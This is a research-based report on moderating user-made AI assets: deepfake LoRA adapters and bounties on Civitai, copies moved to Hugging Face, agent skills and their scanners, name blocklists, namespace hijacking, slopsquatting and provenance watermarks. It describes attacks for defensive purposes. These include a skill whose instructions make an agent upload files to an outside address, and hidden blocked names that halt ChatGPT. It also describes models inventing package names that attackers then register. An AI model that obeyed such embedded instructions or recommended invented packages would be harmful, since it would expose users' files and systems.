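Researchers rely on the same labels. Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's programming interface to collect every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". By December 2024 there were 34,439, and 80% carried a LoRA tag. People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. The 100 most popular accounted for only about a tenth of the downloads, so removing only those would have left the models responsible for most downloads still available.

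The count relies on uploaders to tag models honestly and consistently, so it misses untagged models of real people and includes any models tagged by mistake. Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

Tags are an even weaker guide to how people used the models. About 14.5% of the models were tagged "sexy", but only 0.2% were tagged "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw" (not safe for work). Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had good reason to avoid the explicit tags. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models to see what they produced.

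They also looked more closely at a smaller set of 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of image generators, from Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged whether each variant was meant to reproduce a real person from its name and description.

| Host | Stable Diffusion variants of real people | Flux variants of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 799 of 7,119 (11%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |
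| Hugging Face | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 186 of 1,286 (14%) |

Of the roughly 2,080 models of real people in this set, 96% depicted women. None of the descriptions examined mentioned consent. The set excludes rarely used models and, for Civitai, everything except adapters, so the percentages do not apply to everything on either site.

Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people in it. Hawkins and colleagues thought this rule probably covered all 197 of the models they found there. Civitai prohibited mature or suggestive depictions of real people, but it applied this rule to the sample pictures on a model's page rather than to the model itself. An uploader who advertised a model with a fully clothed portrait therefore did not strictly break the rule, whatever the model could produce.

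### Paid requests for adapters

Civitai also let users pay each other to make assets through "bounties", which were public requests with a reward in the site's virtual currency. The user who posted a bounty chose a winner from the entries. When the feature began, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one bounty targeting a private person with no significant presence online.

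*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. About 62% were for LoRA adapters and 30% for images, so most were for a reusable tool. The average reward was about $5 to $6, not counting any payments arranged in the comments.

The researchers identified 323 requests for deepfakes, which they define as media that depict identifiable real people. Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Civitai displayed a notice on some deepfake requests that it permitted only work-safe images and non-commercial use, with instructions for the person depicted to request removal.

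| Type of deepfake request | Number | With the notice | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not explicit | 299 | 256 (85.6%) | 43 |
| Explicit | 24 | 14 (58.3%) | 10 |

The notice was therefore missing most often from explicit requests, where it mattered most. The second percentage is imprecise because there were only 24 explicit requests, so each counts for about four percentage points. The researchers may also have missed some explicit requests, because they used a language model to find candidates and gave it only the titles and descriptions of bounties whose pictures were too explicit for it to process.

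The notice stated the rule but did not stop people from posting, accepting or fulfilling a request, and it would not have done so even if it had appeared on every request. It also could not show whether the person depicted had agreed. In three bounties, the requesters claimed to want pictures of themselves. In a fourth, after other users objected, the requester replied that the example pictures showed his wife. Civitai had no procedure for checking such claims, and a wife who had not agreed might never have learned of the request.

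A bounty gives the host an unusually early chance to intervene, because the host can refuse the request before anyone has made the adapter. Civitai banned bounties for depictions of real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued.

### The Civitai ban and the copies

In May 2025 Civitai extended the ban to all models designed to reproduce real people. It attributed the decision partly to new laws in the US and Europe, and it was also under pressure from its payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

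Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the ban, 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The figure comes from the records of Wagner and Cetinic, who had collected data on 231,252 Civitai models in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). It is consistent with Hawkins and colleagues' count. Users were adding almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models a month in December 2024, and at that pace the total would have reached about 46,000 by May.

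Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it removed the models. Users had already begun organising to save them, and hundreds joined a chat channel to do so. They copied more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face, sometimes using a program that moved files in batches. If all of these were among the 50,000 Civitai deleted, about a tenth of the deleted models reappeared there. Users may have copied others elsewhere.

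On Hugging Face, the copies that 404 Media examined had generic names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching for a celebrity's name would not find them, and a moderator could not tell from the names what they were. Users located them through a separate index that matched each copy to its old name. Transformer found that some other files had explicit names and sat in folders full of similar material, so a moderator could have found those by reading file names.

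The 404 Media reporter found the copies by entering the researchers' records, which included a hash for each deleted model, into the index. Hugging Face could have used the same hashes to look for at least the exact copies among its own files. Instead it removed only some of the models that Transformer reported, and when Transformer's article was last updated, it had not banned the few users who had uploaded much of the material. The two outlets' accounts also suggest that the rules were unclear. 404 Media found nothing in Hugging Face's policy that explicitly prohibited models of real people, whereas Hawkins and colleagues had read its consent rule as covering them.

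### How much of the material survives

In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) tracked harmful image models across eight hosting sites up to May 2026 and counted 23,947, of which 95% were LoRA adapters. They classed a model as harmful if at least one large host's policy prohibits or restricts what it advertises, so the total includes many models of copyrighted characters and of sexual content that depicts no real person. Only 935 advertised the likeness of a real person. The total counts copies and versions separately. A language model sorted the models by their descriptions, with 90% accuracy in a test. Models whose descriptions hid their purpose would not appear in the count.

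About 41% of the 23,947 harmful models were copies that one site had taken from another. Most of these copies were on an archive site that publishes no content policy. Of the 8,318 harmful models on that site, 997 (12%) were no longer available on Civitai, where they first appeared.

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, report a much higher figure. They collected the model links that users posted on an anonymous forum for requesting and sharing sexual deepfakes. Nearly all the links to explicit models led to a single archive site, and 63% of the models shared through it had been deleted from their original host at least once.

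The two percentages measure different things. Wang and colleagues counted everything harmful they could identify on one archive, while Cui and colleagues counted models that forum users were still sharing, and people have more reason to share an archive link when the original has gone. Cui and colleagues also included only links that still worked, so their sample excluded any model that hosts had removed everywhere. Their 63% is therefore not the rate at which removal fails, but it does show that much of what this community used was still available after a deletion.

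People also moved their activity elsewhere. The day after Civitai tightened its content rules in April 2025, a large batch of harmful models from the site appeared on the archive. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that people briefly shared more models and other resources on an anonymous forum in July and August 2025, about two months after the ban on models of real people. The timing suggests that some users moved there from Civitai, but the study does not show that the ban caused the rise.

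Removing adapters of real people would protect celebrities most. Almost all the explicit adapters of particular people that users shared on the forum depicted famous women, but about 56% of the 24,105 deepfakes that Cui and colleagues collected there in early 2026 depicted people who were not celebrities. Someone who wants a sexual picture of a classmate can now often use an editing tool and a single photograph instead of training an adapter on 20 photographs, and a ban on adapters doesn't affect that method.

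### Custom chatbots

Text-based assets are easier to inspect. A custom GPT, for example, is a version of ChatGPT that a user sets up with written instructions, and sometimes with files or connections to other services, without changing the underlying model. The user can then publish it in OpenAI's store.

The available figures suggest that only a small share of custom GPTs clearly violate policy. A study by Shen and colleagues, cited in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covered 755,297 custom GPTs and identified 2,051 that broke policy, for example by leaking private information or generating harmful content. That is about 0.3%, and the share would be higher if the study's methods missed any violations.

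Custom GPTs run on OpenAI's servers, so the company can apply its checks to each conversation and can remove a GPT for everyone. Somebody could copy the instructions into a new GPT, but it would run on the same servers. Once someone has downloaded an adapter, its host can't check how that copy is used or remove the adapter for everyone.

Some user-made chatbots are hard to judge even when their instructions can be read. In August 2025 Reuters reported on user-made chatbots on Meta's platforms that imitated celebrities. The instructions for such a chatbot can be a single sentence, and a flirtatious reply may be acceptable from an invented character but not from one posing as a real actress. A filter that checks only the latest message misses this difference. The check has to cover the chatbot's name, picture and instructions as well as its replies, and distinguish impersonation from obvious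 parody.

### Skills that run on the user's computer

An agent skill is usually a folder containing a text file of instructions, such as how to summarise a spreadsheet, and sometimes programs for the agent to run. A skill often runs with all the permissions of the person who installed it, so a malicious one can steal passwords or send private files to a stranger. The attack can be in the program or in the text. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet skill whose last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address, supposedly to validate it.

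A warning label can be a real safeguard on an agent skill, because the person who installs the skill is the likely victim, wants to avoid the harm and may act on the warning. The label is almost useless against someone who downloads an adapter to make NCII, because that person wants the harmful result and the victim is somebody else.

Skills are multiplying faster than people can review them. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, found that ClawHub, the public registry for an agent called OpenClaw, grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in 91 days. In June 2026, 78% of its skills had no stars or comments, and 85% of the skills the researchers could read showed signs of using sensitive powers, such as running commands or reading files. These signs come from matching patterns in the text, so they don't mean that a skill is dangerous.

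To estimate how many skills are malicious, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 from two other registries in January 2026 and searched them for patterns associated with attacks. They ran each of the 4,287 that matched in an isolated environment containing fake passwords and recorded what it did. Two reviewers examined the 762 that behaved suspiciously and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. One attacker was responsible for more than half of these. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

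This total could be too low or too high. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and each run lasted at most a minute, so they would have missed an attack with a long delay. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 and agreed that 95 were malicious. They classed the other 62 as harmless, risky without bad intent, or too unclear to judge, although both teams had tried to separate deliberate attacks from careless design.

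### Scanners that disagree

Registries rely heavily on automatic scanners, which give very different results. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected 238,180 skills and compared the scanners on two registries. The strictest flagged 41.9% of the skills it examined and the most lenient 3.8%. Five scanners, including two the researchers ran themselves, all examined the same 27,111 skills. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five.

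Scanners can disagree because they check for different things, so disagreement alone does not show which one is right. Xiong and Zhang therefore asked two people to label 180 skills from a pool of 276 whose exact files they could verify. After weighting the results to represent the pool, they found that ClawHub's three scanners each caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look, which is a much broader standard than malice. These rates do not apply to the whole registry because the pool was small and unusual.

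Yang and colleagues ran a larger test with 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, most of which researchers had written for testing. The best scanner that registries use missed 4.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of the harmless ones. A free scanner that no registry used missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones.

Malicious skills are so rare that these error rates are less tolerable than they look. The table applies the rates to a registry of 100,000 skills, of which 160 are malicious, roughly the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed.

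| | Best scanner in use at a registry | Best scanner overall |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills missed | 8 | 11 |
| Harmless skills flagged | About 17,800 | About 6,300 |
| Share of flagged skills that are malicious | 0.8% | 2.3% |

Users would soon learn to ignore warnings from either scanner. A registry that deleted every skill its scanner flagged would lose thousands of useful ones.

Many false alarms occur because a scanner flags a sensitive action without checking whether the skill needs it. For example, a skill for managing cloud servers has to read a password, but one described as a calculator does not. Some misses occur because a scanner detects the malicious instruction but rates it as minor or dismisses it in a later review. Yang and colleagues rewrote one scanner's instructions to address these mistakes and improved its average accuracy score in eight of nine settings.

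Holzbauer and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by examining the software project around each skill. For 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged, they checked whether the skill fitted the project's code and documentation, and whether the project itself looked suspicious. Only 15 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious. Without caching, the analysis cost about one cent per case. The method works best for honest projects, because an attacker can write convincing documentation. The study also excluded ClawHub, whose skills have no surrounding project. Attackers distributed hundreds of malicious skills there in early 2026.

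### What hosts can do

A review at upload can stop an asset before anyone copies it. According to Hawkins and colleagues, Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM, and removing another five to ten models a month. This suggests that a host can screen uploads when it chooses to, though the figures don't include the models it missed. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest that hosts require evidence of consent for any model of a real person. Checking consent is more practical for an adapter than for a picture, because one decision covers everything people later make with the adapter. But uploaders could forge the evidence, and a host might never ask for it if the adapter has a generic name.

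In test generation, the host loads an adapter and examines the pictures it makes. This does not depend on labels, but the host may still struggle to tell a harmful adapter from its base model. Wang and colleagues tested 170 harmful models on prompts from the categories they advertised and had another model rate the pictures for harm from 1 to 5. The harmful models averaged 3.42, or 3.49 with the activation words that the uploaders recommended, while the unmodified base models averaged 3.07. A host that looked only for harmful pictures would also flag many ordinary base models.

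For adapters of real people, the host could generate images and check whether the same recognisable face keeps appearing. It would then need to find out whose face it is and whether that person agreed. In the United States, the host can't generate images to test an adapter suspected of producing CSAM, so Suriyakumar and colleagues' method, which reads a model's internal signals, is more suitable there.

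The equivalent for skills is a trial run like the one Liu and colleagues carried out, in which a registry could run every new skill with fake passwords and watch where it sends them. The result applies only to the version the registry ran. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose listings pointed to abandoned software projects that a stranger could take over and fill with new code. A registry that stores its own copy of each skill avoids this problem because users install the same files it checked.

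Limits on reach keep an asset online but make it less visible or less profitable. Before the full ban, Civitai stopped people earning money from content that depicted real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Such limits affect people who browse the site more than people who follow a link from a forum. They could work better for skills. The most popular 10% of skills on ClawHub received 47% of all downloads, so a registry could require human review before making a skill prominent, and those reviews would cover nearly half of downloads.

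Removing copies requires hosts to cooperate. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts share hashes of banned models and notify each other when they remove one. Shared hashes would catch exact copies with little computation, but not adapters whose weights someone has changed. A fingerprint of the adapter's behaviour, like the one Suriyakumar and colleagues compute, might survive such a change, although they tested it for sorting adapters into types, not for recognising a particular one. Attackers also republish the same agent skill under a new name or author, according to *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), which confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub.

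Acting against accounts as well as files would help. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's files to just 424 Hugging Face accounts. About 80% of the repositories that held the files had an empty or missing description. An empty description doesn't break any rules, but an account with thousands of unlabelled adapters is an obvious one for a host to check first.

Wang and colleagues also found that two companies offered copies of 3,930 of the harmful models and ran them for customers on the companies' own servers. Those companies can therefore filter prompts and pictures, even if nobody checked the model when its maker first uploaded it.

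## Names, titles and tags

Hosts often judge uploads by their names and tags. A filter may block any request that contains a certain name, and a program may use a name to select which file to download. All three methods fail when the name or tag doesn't match the person or file it is supposed to identify.

### Lists of forbidden names

A service with a name blocklist refuses any request that contains a listed name. OpenAI used a blocklist of celebrity names when it launched DALL-E 2. Such a list stops people who type a famous name and give up when refused.

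A filter that only matches listed names can miss a person who is described indirectly. For example, if an actress is on the list, a prompt that describes her only by a role she played in a certain film will pass because it doesn't contain her name. The image model may still draw her, because it learned to associate the role with her face from captions in its training data. To catch this, the service needs a check that identifies the person, such as a language model that reads the whole prompt or a face comparison on the finished picture.

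The filter can also block requests about other people with the same name. If a nurse shares the actress's name, the filter blocks her request for a birthday card with her own name on it. A longer list covers more famous people but also blocks requests about more of their namesakes.

A list of famous names cannot protect private people, and recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of the requests that AI Forensics logged on Hugging Face. Adding private people to the list would not solve the problem. The company would have to collect the names of people who fear abuse, and many of them share their names with others. Someone who uploads a classmate's photograph also does not need to type the classmate's name.

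### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT ended the conversation with an error message whenever one man's name came up. They soon found at least five more names with the same effect, including the names of an Australian mayor and two American law professors. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the errors to a fixed filter on the model's output. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, so the filter applied to ChatGPT rather than the model itself.

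The mayor's name was probably the first on the list. He had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery, when in fact he had exposed the misconduct. In April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. It did this by blocking his name, which also blocked every true statement about him.

ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about one of the law professors, who said that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Ars Technica inferred that complaints about false claims also explained why the other names triggered errors. This is plausible, but another man who did sue OpenAI for defamation could use his name in ChatGPT without an error. OpenAI did not answer the reporters' questions.

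OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy. It later added that one of its tools had flagged the first of the names by mistake, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. The company unblocked that name in early December. The New York Times' *Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (2024) reported that the other names still ended the chat at that point.

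The filter responded to an exact string of letters. Some users guessed that OpenAI had meant to block a particular man whose full name contains the string, but ZME Science reported that ChatGPT readily discussed him under a shorter form of his name. He said he had never asked for a block. The filter affected everyone who shared the name. A teacher with a pupil of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Futurism's *Blame John Mayer* describes a user who chose the blocked name as their display name, which ChatGPT then refused to acknowledge.

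Exact matching can do more damage elsewhere. The New York Times reported on a theatre professor with the same name, which a Chechen rebel on a terrorist watch list had once used as an alias. The professor had trouble with travel, payments and academic correspondence until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not say whether his case was related to the ChatGPT error.

A blocked name also lets outsiders interrupt other people's sessions. One engineer wrote the name in faint lettering on a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. A user who overlooked the lettering would not have known why. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could add a blocked name to its text to keep ChatGPT from processing the page.

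### Searching for suggestive words

Moderators can look for harmful models with the same search terms that other people use to find them. In January 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms often associated with NCII and CSAM, all of them ordinary words such as "realistic". The search returned over 26,000 models.

Kamachee and colleagues warn that such a term in a model's name does not clearly show what the model is for. They present the total as a reason to think that the platforms, particularly Civitai, may host many abusive models, but it is not a count of those models. The searches covered only generators of explicit images and video on Civitai, but image and video generators of every kind on Hugging Face. A model that matches two of the terms may also appear twice in the total.

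Suppose a moderator runs such a search on a site that hosts 100,000 models, of which 1,000 are for making NCII. The search word appears in the names of 40% of the abusive models and 10% of the others.

| | Abusive models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Name contains the word | 400 | 9,900 |
| Name doesn't contain it | 600 | 89,100 |

The search returns 10,300 models, and about 4% of them are abusive, compared with 1% across the whole site. A moderator who starts with these results will find abusive models about four times as fast as one who picks models at random. But deleting every result would remove 9,900 models that aren't abusive and leave 600 abusive ones online.

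Researchers' own counts have the same weakness. To measure how often people used each of ten video generators, Kamachee and colleagues searched for the generators' names. Their search terms included "Cosmos" and "mochi", which is also a Japanese rice cake. The generator Mochi 1 had 13.6% of the hits for non-explicit models on Civitai and an archive of it, but only 4.4% of the hits in general Reddit forums. Some of the difference could come from models unrelated to the generator.

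### What a banned tag hides

When a host bans a tag attached to abusive models, people browsing the site have a harder time finding those models, and some will stop looking. But the files stay online under other labels, and regular users can still find them, as they did with the copies of Civitai's banned models on Hugging Face.

Without tags, moderators and researchers also lose a tool. Hawkins and colleagues could count almost 35,000 models of real people only because uploaders had tagged them "Celebrity". Kamachee and colleagues considered more than 50 websites, apps and other platforms for their study of video generators, but kept only six Reddit forums, Civitai and the archive because the others offered no way to count search hits or tags for each model.

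This argument is based on how searching works, because no study cited here has measured how a tag ban affects detection. It is consistent with the fact that uploaders of celebrity models on Civitai rarely used explicit tags.

One compromise is to remove the tag from public search but keep it in the moderators' tools. This works for models already uploaded, but uploaders will stop using the tag once they learn that it leads to deletion. A host therefore gains most by reviewing everything under a tag before announcing a ban, and then relying on checks that don't depend on labels, such as test generation.

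### Model names that a stranger can claim

Programs also rely on names. An app maker using a model from Hugging Face usually writes the model's name into the app's code, in the form Author/ModelName, and the app downloads whatever is stored under that name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed that the name can later refer to somebody else's model.

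When an author deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register its name. Suppose Larkspur's developer publishes an older version of the model there as Larkspur/Photo-1 and later deletes the account. A stranger can then register the name Larkspur and upload a malicious file called Photo-1. Any app that still requests Larkspur/Photo-1 will download the stranger's file.

If a developer deletes their Hugging Face account, apps can no longer download the model, and an app maker may notice the failure before a stranger registers the account name. There is no such warning if the developer first transferred the model to a new owner, because Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one and the app keeps working. If a stranger then registers the deleted account's name, the redirect stops and the app receives the stranger's file without interruption.

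Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. On each, they found several models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, they registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that would connect back to their own computers. When they deployed the models through the cloud services, they gained access to the machines that ran them. On Vertex AI, their access was limited to a sealed-off environment, while on Azure they got the permissions of the service running the model. They removed the code after the test.

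They also searched public software projects on GitHub and found thousands, some of them well known, that referred to names a stranger could claim. Kaggle, another Google-owned platform, offered several models with the same weakness. A user of one of these services could therefore receive a malicious file without ever visiting Hugging Face.

After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose authors had disappeared and blocking those models from deployment on Vertex AI. The researchers reported no similar fix by Microsoft or Hugging Face, and wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained.

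A stranger can also impersonate a company without taking over an abandoned name. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes people registering organisations on Hugging Face under names that match or resemble those of known companies. An app with the correct name in its code is safe from this, but a person searching for a company's models may choose the imitation.

### Software packages that models invent

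Text models that write code can introduce a false name themselves. Programmers rely on packages, bundles of ready-made code that they download by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A model may recommend a package that doesn't exist. If an attacker has registered the invented name and uploaded malicious code, anyone who follows the recommendation installs that code.

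The practice has been called slopsquatting since April 2025. *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025) traces the word to a conversation about registries' logs of failed requests. An attacker could use those logs to see which missing packages people had tried to install.

In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024; USENIX Security 2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code, collected 2.23 million package recommendations and compared them with lists of the packages on PyPI and npm. About 440,000 of the recommendations (19.7%) were for packages that did not exist, with 205,474 different names among them.

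Many of the invented names were predictable. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never did. An attacker can therefore find the names that recur by asking the model repeatedly. Ordinary protection against misspelled names would miss most invented names, because only 13.4% of those in Python were within two characters of a real one.

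Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models.

| | Spracklen and colleagues | Churilov |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 16, from 2023 and 2024 | 5, from October 2025 to March 2026 |
| Pieces of code | 576,000 | 199,840 |
| Invented share, commercial models | 5.2% on average | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| Invented share, open models | 21.7% on average | 4.8% (one model) |
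| Language with more inventions | JavaScript | Python |

The comparison is rough because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking the models to list the packages they needed, while Churilov took names from the code and the installation commands. Churilov also left out smaller open models, which may still invent names more often, and agents that can look up a package before recommending it.

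All five newer models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. This is another blind spot the models share, and asking a second model to write the code would not remove it.

Few attackers seem to have exploited invented package names. People registered 25 of 2,282 such names, about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and some people register invented names to keep attackers from using them.

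Churilov published the list of 104 names by mistake. People registered one of those names and 24 of the other 2,178, about 1% of each group. A sample this small could reliably have detected only a rise to about 10%, so it doesn't establish that publishing such lists is safe.

The five models also suggested at least 23 package names that attackers had already used to distribute malware. For 13 of these, npm had replaced the package with a harmless placeholder, so nobody else could claim the name. Hugging Face could protect deleted authors' names in a similar way.

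A single commonly invented package name may be enough for an attack. *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026) reports that a researcher registered one such name as an empty package and recorded over 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of people affected was probably smaller.

### Why checking that a name exists is not enough

Rejecting recommended package names that aren't in the registry catches an invented name only until an attacker registers it. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, call the result an "illusion of verification", because the malicious package passes the check and installs normally.

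*Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) adds a second check, a classifier that examines a package's name and registry information. Half of the names the system flagged were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so a lookup alone would have accepted them.

Developers can also try to make the model invent fewer names. Spracklen and colleagues tested several methods on two open models.

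| Method | DeepSeek | CodeLlama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| Adding descriptions of real packages to the prompt | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Asking the model to check its own answer | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning on answers with real packages | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Fine-tuning reduced invented package names the most but made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek's score on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. Adding package information to the prompt avoids this loss. This method lowered the average rate of invented Python packages across eight models from 24.7% to 11.5% in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking each name while the model is still writing it. If that check uses the registry's current list, it will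 also accept a name that an attacker has registered.

### Pinning a file by its hash

A more reliable way to identify a file is by its cryptographic hash. The smallest change to a file changes its hash, which is a drawback when matching abusive pictures but useful for detecting that somebody has replaced a file. The app's makers can use it in four steps:

1. They download the file once and examine it.
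2. They compute its hash, *h*, and store it in the app's code next to the file's name.
3. Whenever the app downloads the file again, it computes the hash of what it received.
4. It uses the file only if *H*(file) = *h*, where *H* is the hash function.

With pinning, an app still uses a file's name to find it, but accepts the file only if its hash matches the expected one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, so an attacker has no realistic way to make a different file with the same hash.

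For models on Hugging Face, Saraf and Balassiano recommend requesting a particular saved version by its identifier. Hugging Face stores each model with the version-control program Git, which computes the identifier from the version's contents and history. If a stranger claims the name Larkspur and uploads another model, the requested version won't be there, and the download will fail. The app may stop working, but it won't run the stranger's code. Its makers can also keep it working by storing their own copy of the model.

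Saraf and Balassiano also advise searching the whole project for model names, including its default settings, examples and comments. If the app's makers pin the main model but leave an old name in a default setting, the app may still download an unpinned file.

Pinning cannot show that the first file was safe. If a programmer installs and pins a malicious package on a model's recommendation, the hash ensures that everyone on the team gets that same package. Spracklen and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review every new package, in addition to pinning. The team also has to update the hash for each new release, or it will miss security fixes.

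## Metadata as a safeguard and as unchecked input

The hash that lets an app recognise a model file can also tie a picture to a statement of its origin, which is a form of metadata. Platforms use this metadata to label AI-generated pictures, but language models may also read metadata and act on instructions hidden in it.

### How a signed origin record works

The main standard for origin records is Content Credentials. Six companies, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, began developing it in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, oversees it, so people often call the standard C2PA.

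Suppose Larkspur's host adds such a record to every picture the model edits:

1. The host's server computes the hash of the finished picture, *h*.
2. It writes a list of statements, called a manifest, which names the generator, gives the time, says that AI altered the picture, and includes *h*.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the host holds.
4. It attaches the manifest, the signature and a certificate to the file. The certificate comes from an outside organisation and links the key to the host's name.

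Anyone can then check the record with the public key in the certificate. The record is valid if:

Verify(public key, manifest, signature) = true and *H*(picture) = *h*

The first condition fails if somebody has changed the manifest, and the second fails if somebody has changed the picture.

A valid record proves who signed the statements in it, not that they are true. If someone uses a camera that signs its photographs to photograph a fake image on a screen, the record will correctly show that the picture came from a camera. Anyone can also delete the whole record, despite the signature. Most pictures online have never had a record, so a missing one is very weak evidence about whether a picture is real.

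Publishers can also sign genuine material. The UK government announced in October 2026 that it was trying this, in Government Communications' *Content Credentials*.

### How the record gets lost

A social network usually makes a smaller, more compressed copy of each uploaded picture. The copy has a different hash, so the original's provenance record doesn't match it, even if the network's software attaches that record to the copy. To preserve the picture's history, the network has to check the old record and then sign a new one that refers to it.

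A screenshot loses the origin record because it saves only what is on the screen, in a new file. Many platforms also delete metadata on upload, with good reason, since a photograph's metadata can reveal where somebody lives, but deleting all of it removes the origin record too.

### Watermarks in the pixels

A watermark can survive all three because it is part of the picture. In a simple version, the generator changes the brightness of each pixel slightly:

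*x*′ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + ε*w*ᵢ

Here *x*ᵢ is the original brightness of pixel *i*, ε is a small number, and *w*ᵢ is either 1 or −1, following a secret pattern. To find the mark, the detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel, multiplies the result by *w*ᵢ, and averages over all *n* pixels. This average is close to ε in a marked picture and close to 0 in an unmarked one, where the positive and negative values nearly cancel.

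Suppose a picture has a million pixels whose brightness typically differs from the average by 50, on a scale from 0 to 255. Chance alone then moves the detector's result by about 50/√1,000,000, or 0.05. If ε is 1, a change nobody would notice, the result for a marked picture is about 20 times the chance variation. If someone crops away three-quarters of the picture, the result is still about ten times the chance variation.

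This works only if the detector can line up the pattern with the pixels. Resizing or rotating the picture would defeat the simple version, so companies use more elaborate ones. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) asks companies to make their marks withstand compression, cropping, rotation, printing and scanning, as far as technically feasible.

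A watermark usually holds much less information than a manifest and is harder for outsiders to check. Anyone who knows the secret pattern could remove it from a fake or discredit a real photograph by adding it. Companies therefore have a reason to restrict their detectors, but then the public has to rely on the companies' answers.

In January 2026, The Intercept (2026) reported that the White House had posted a picture of an arrest altered with Google's AI, after Google's detection system, SynthID, found a watermark in it. A few hours later, Google told the journalists that it could not reproduce the result. The journalists had other evidence that the picture was fake, because the White House had called it a meme and a lawyer present at the arrest disputed what it showed. Without such evidence, outsiders could not have known which result was right.

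Even a company's own detector can be hard to find. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, found detectors for six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of the detectors.

### What platforms did with marked files

In October 2025 The Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's generator Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to read.

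One video is too few to estimate how often each platform labels AI content. It is better evidence of whether a platform removes metadata, because software usually handles every upload the same way. The Washington Post also found a gap earlier in the pipeline. Sora's developer version added neither the visible watermark nor the credentials.

Indicator ran a larger test in the same month. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos from its in-app tool.

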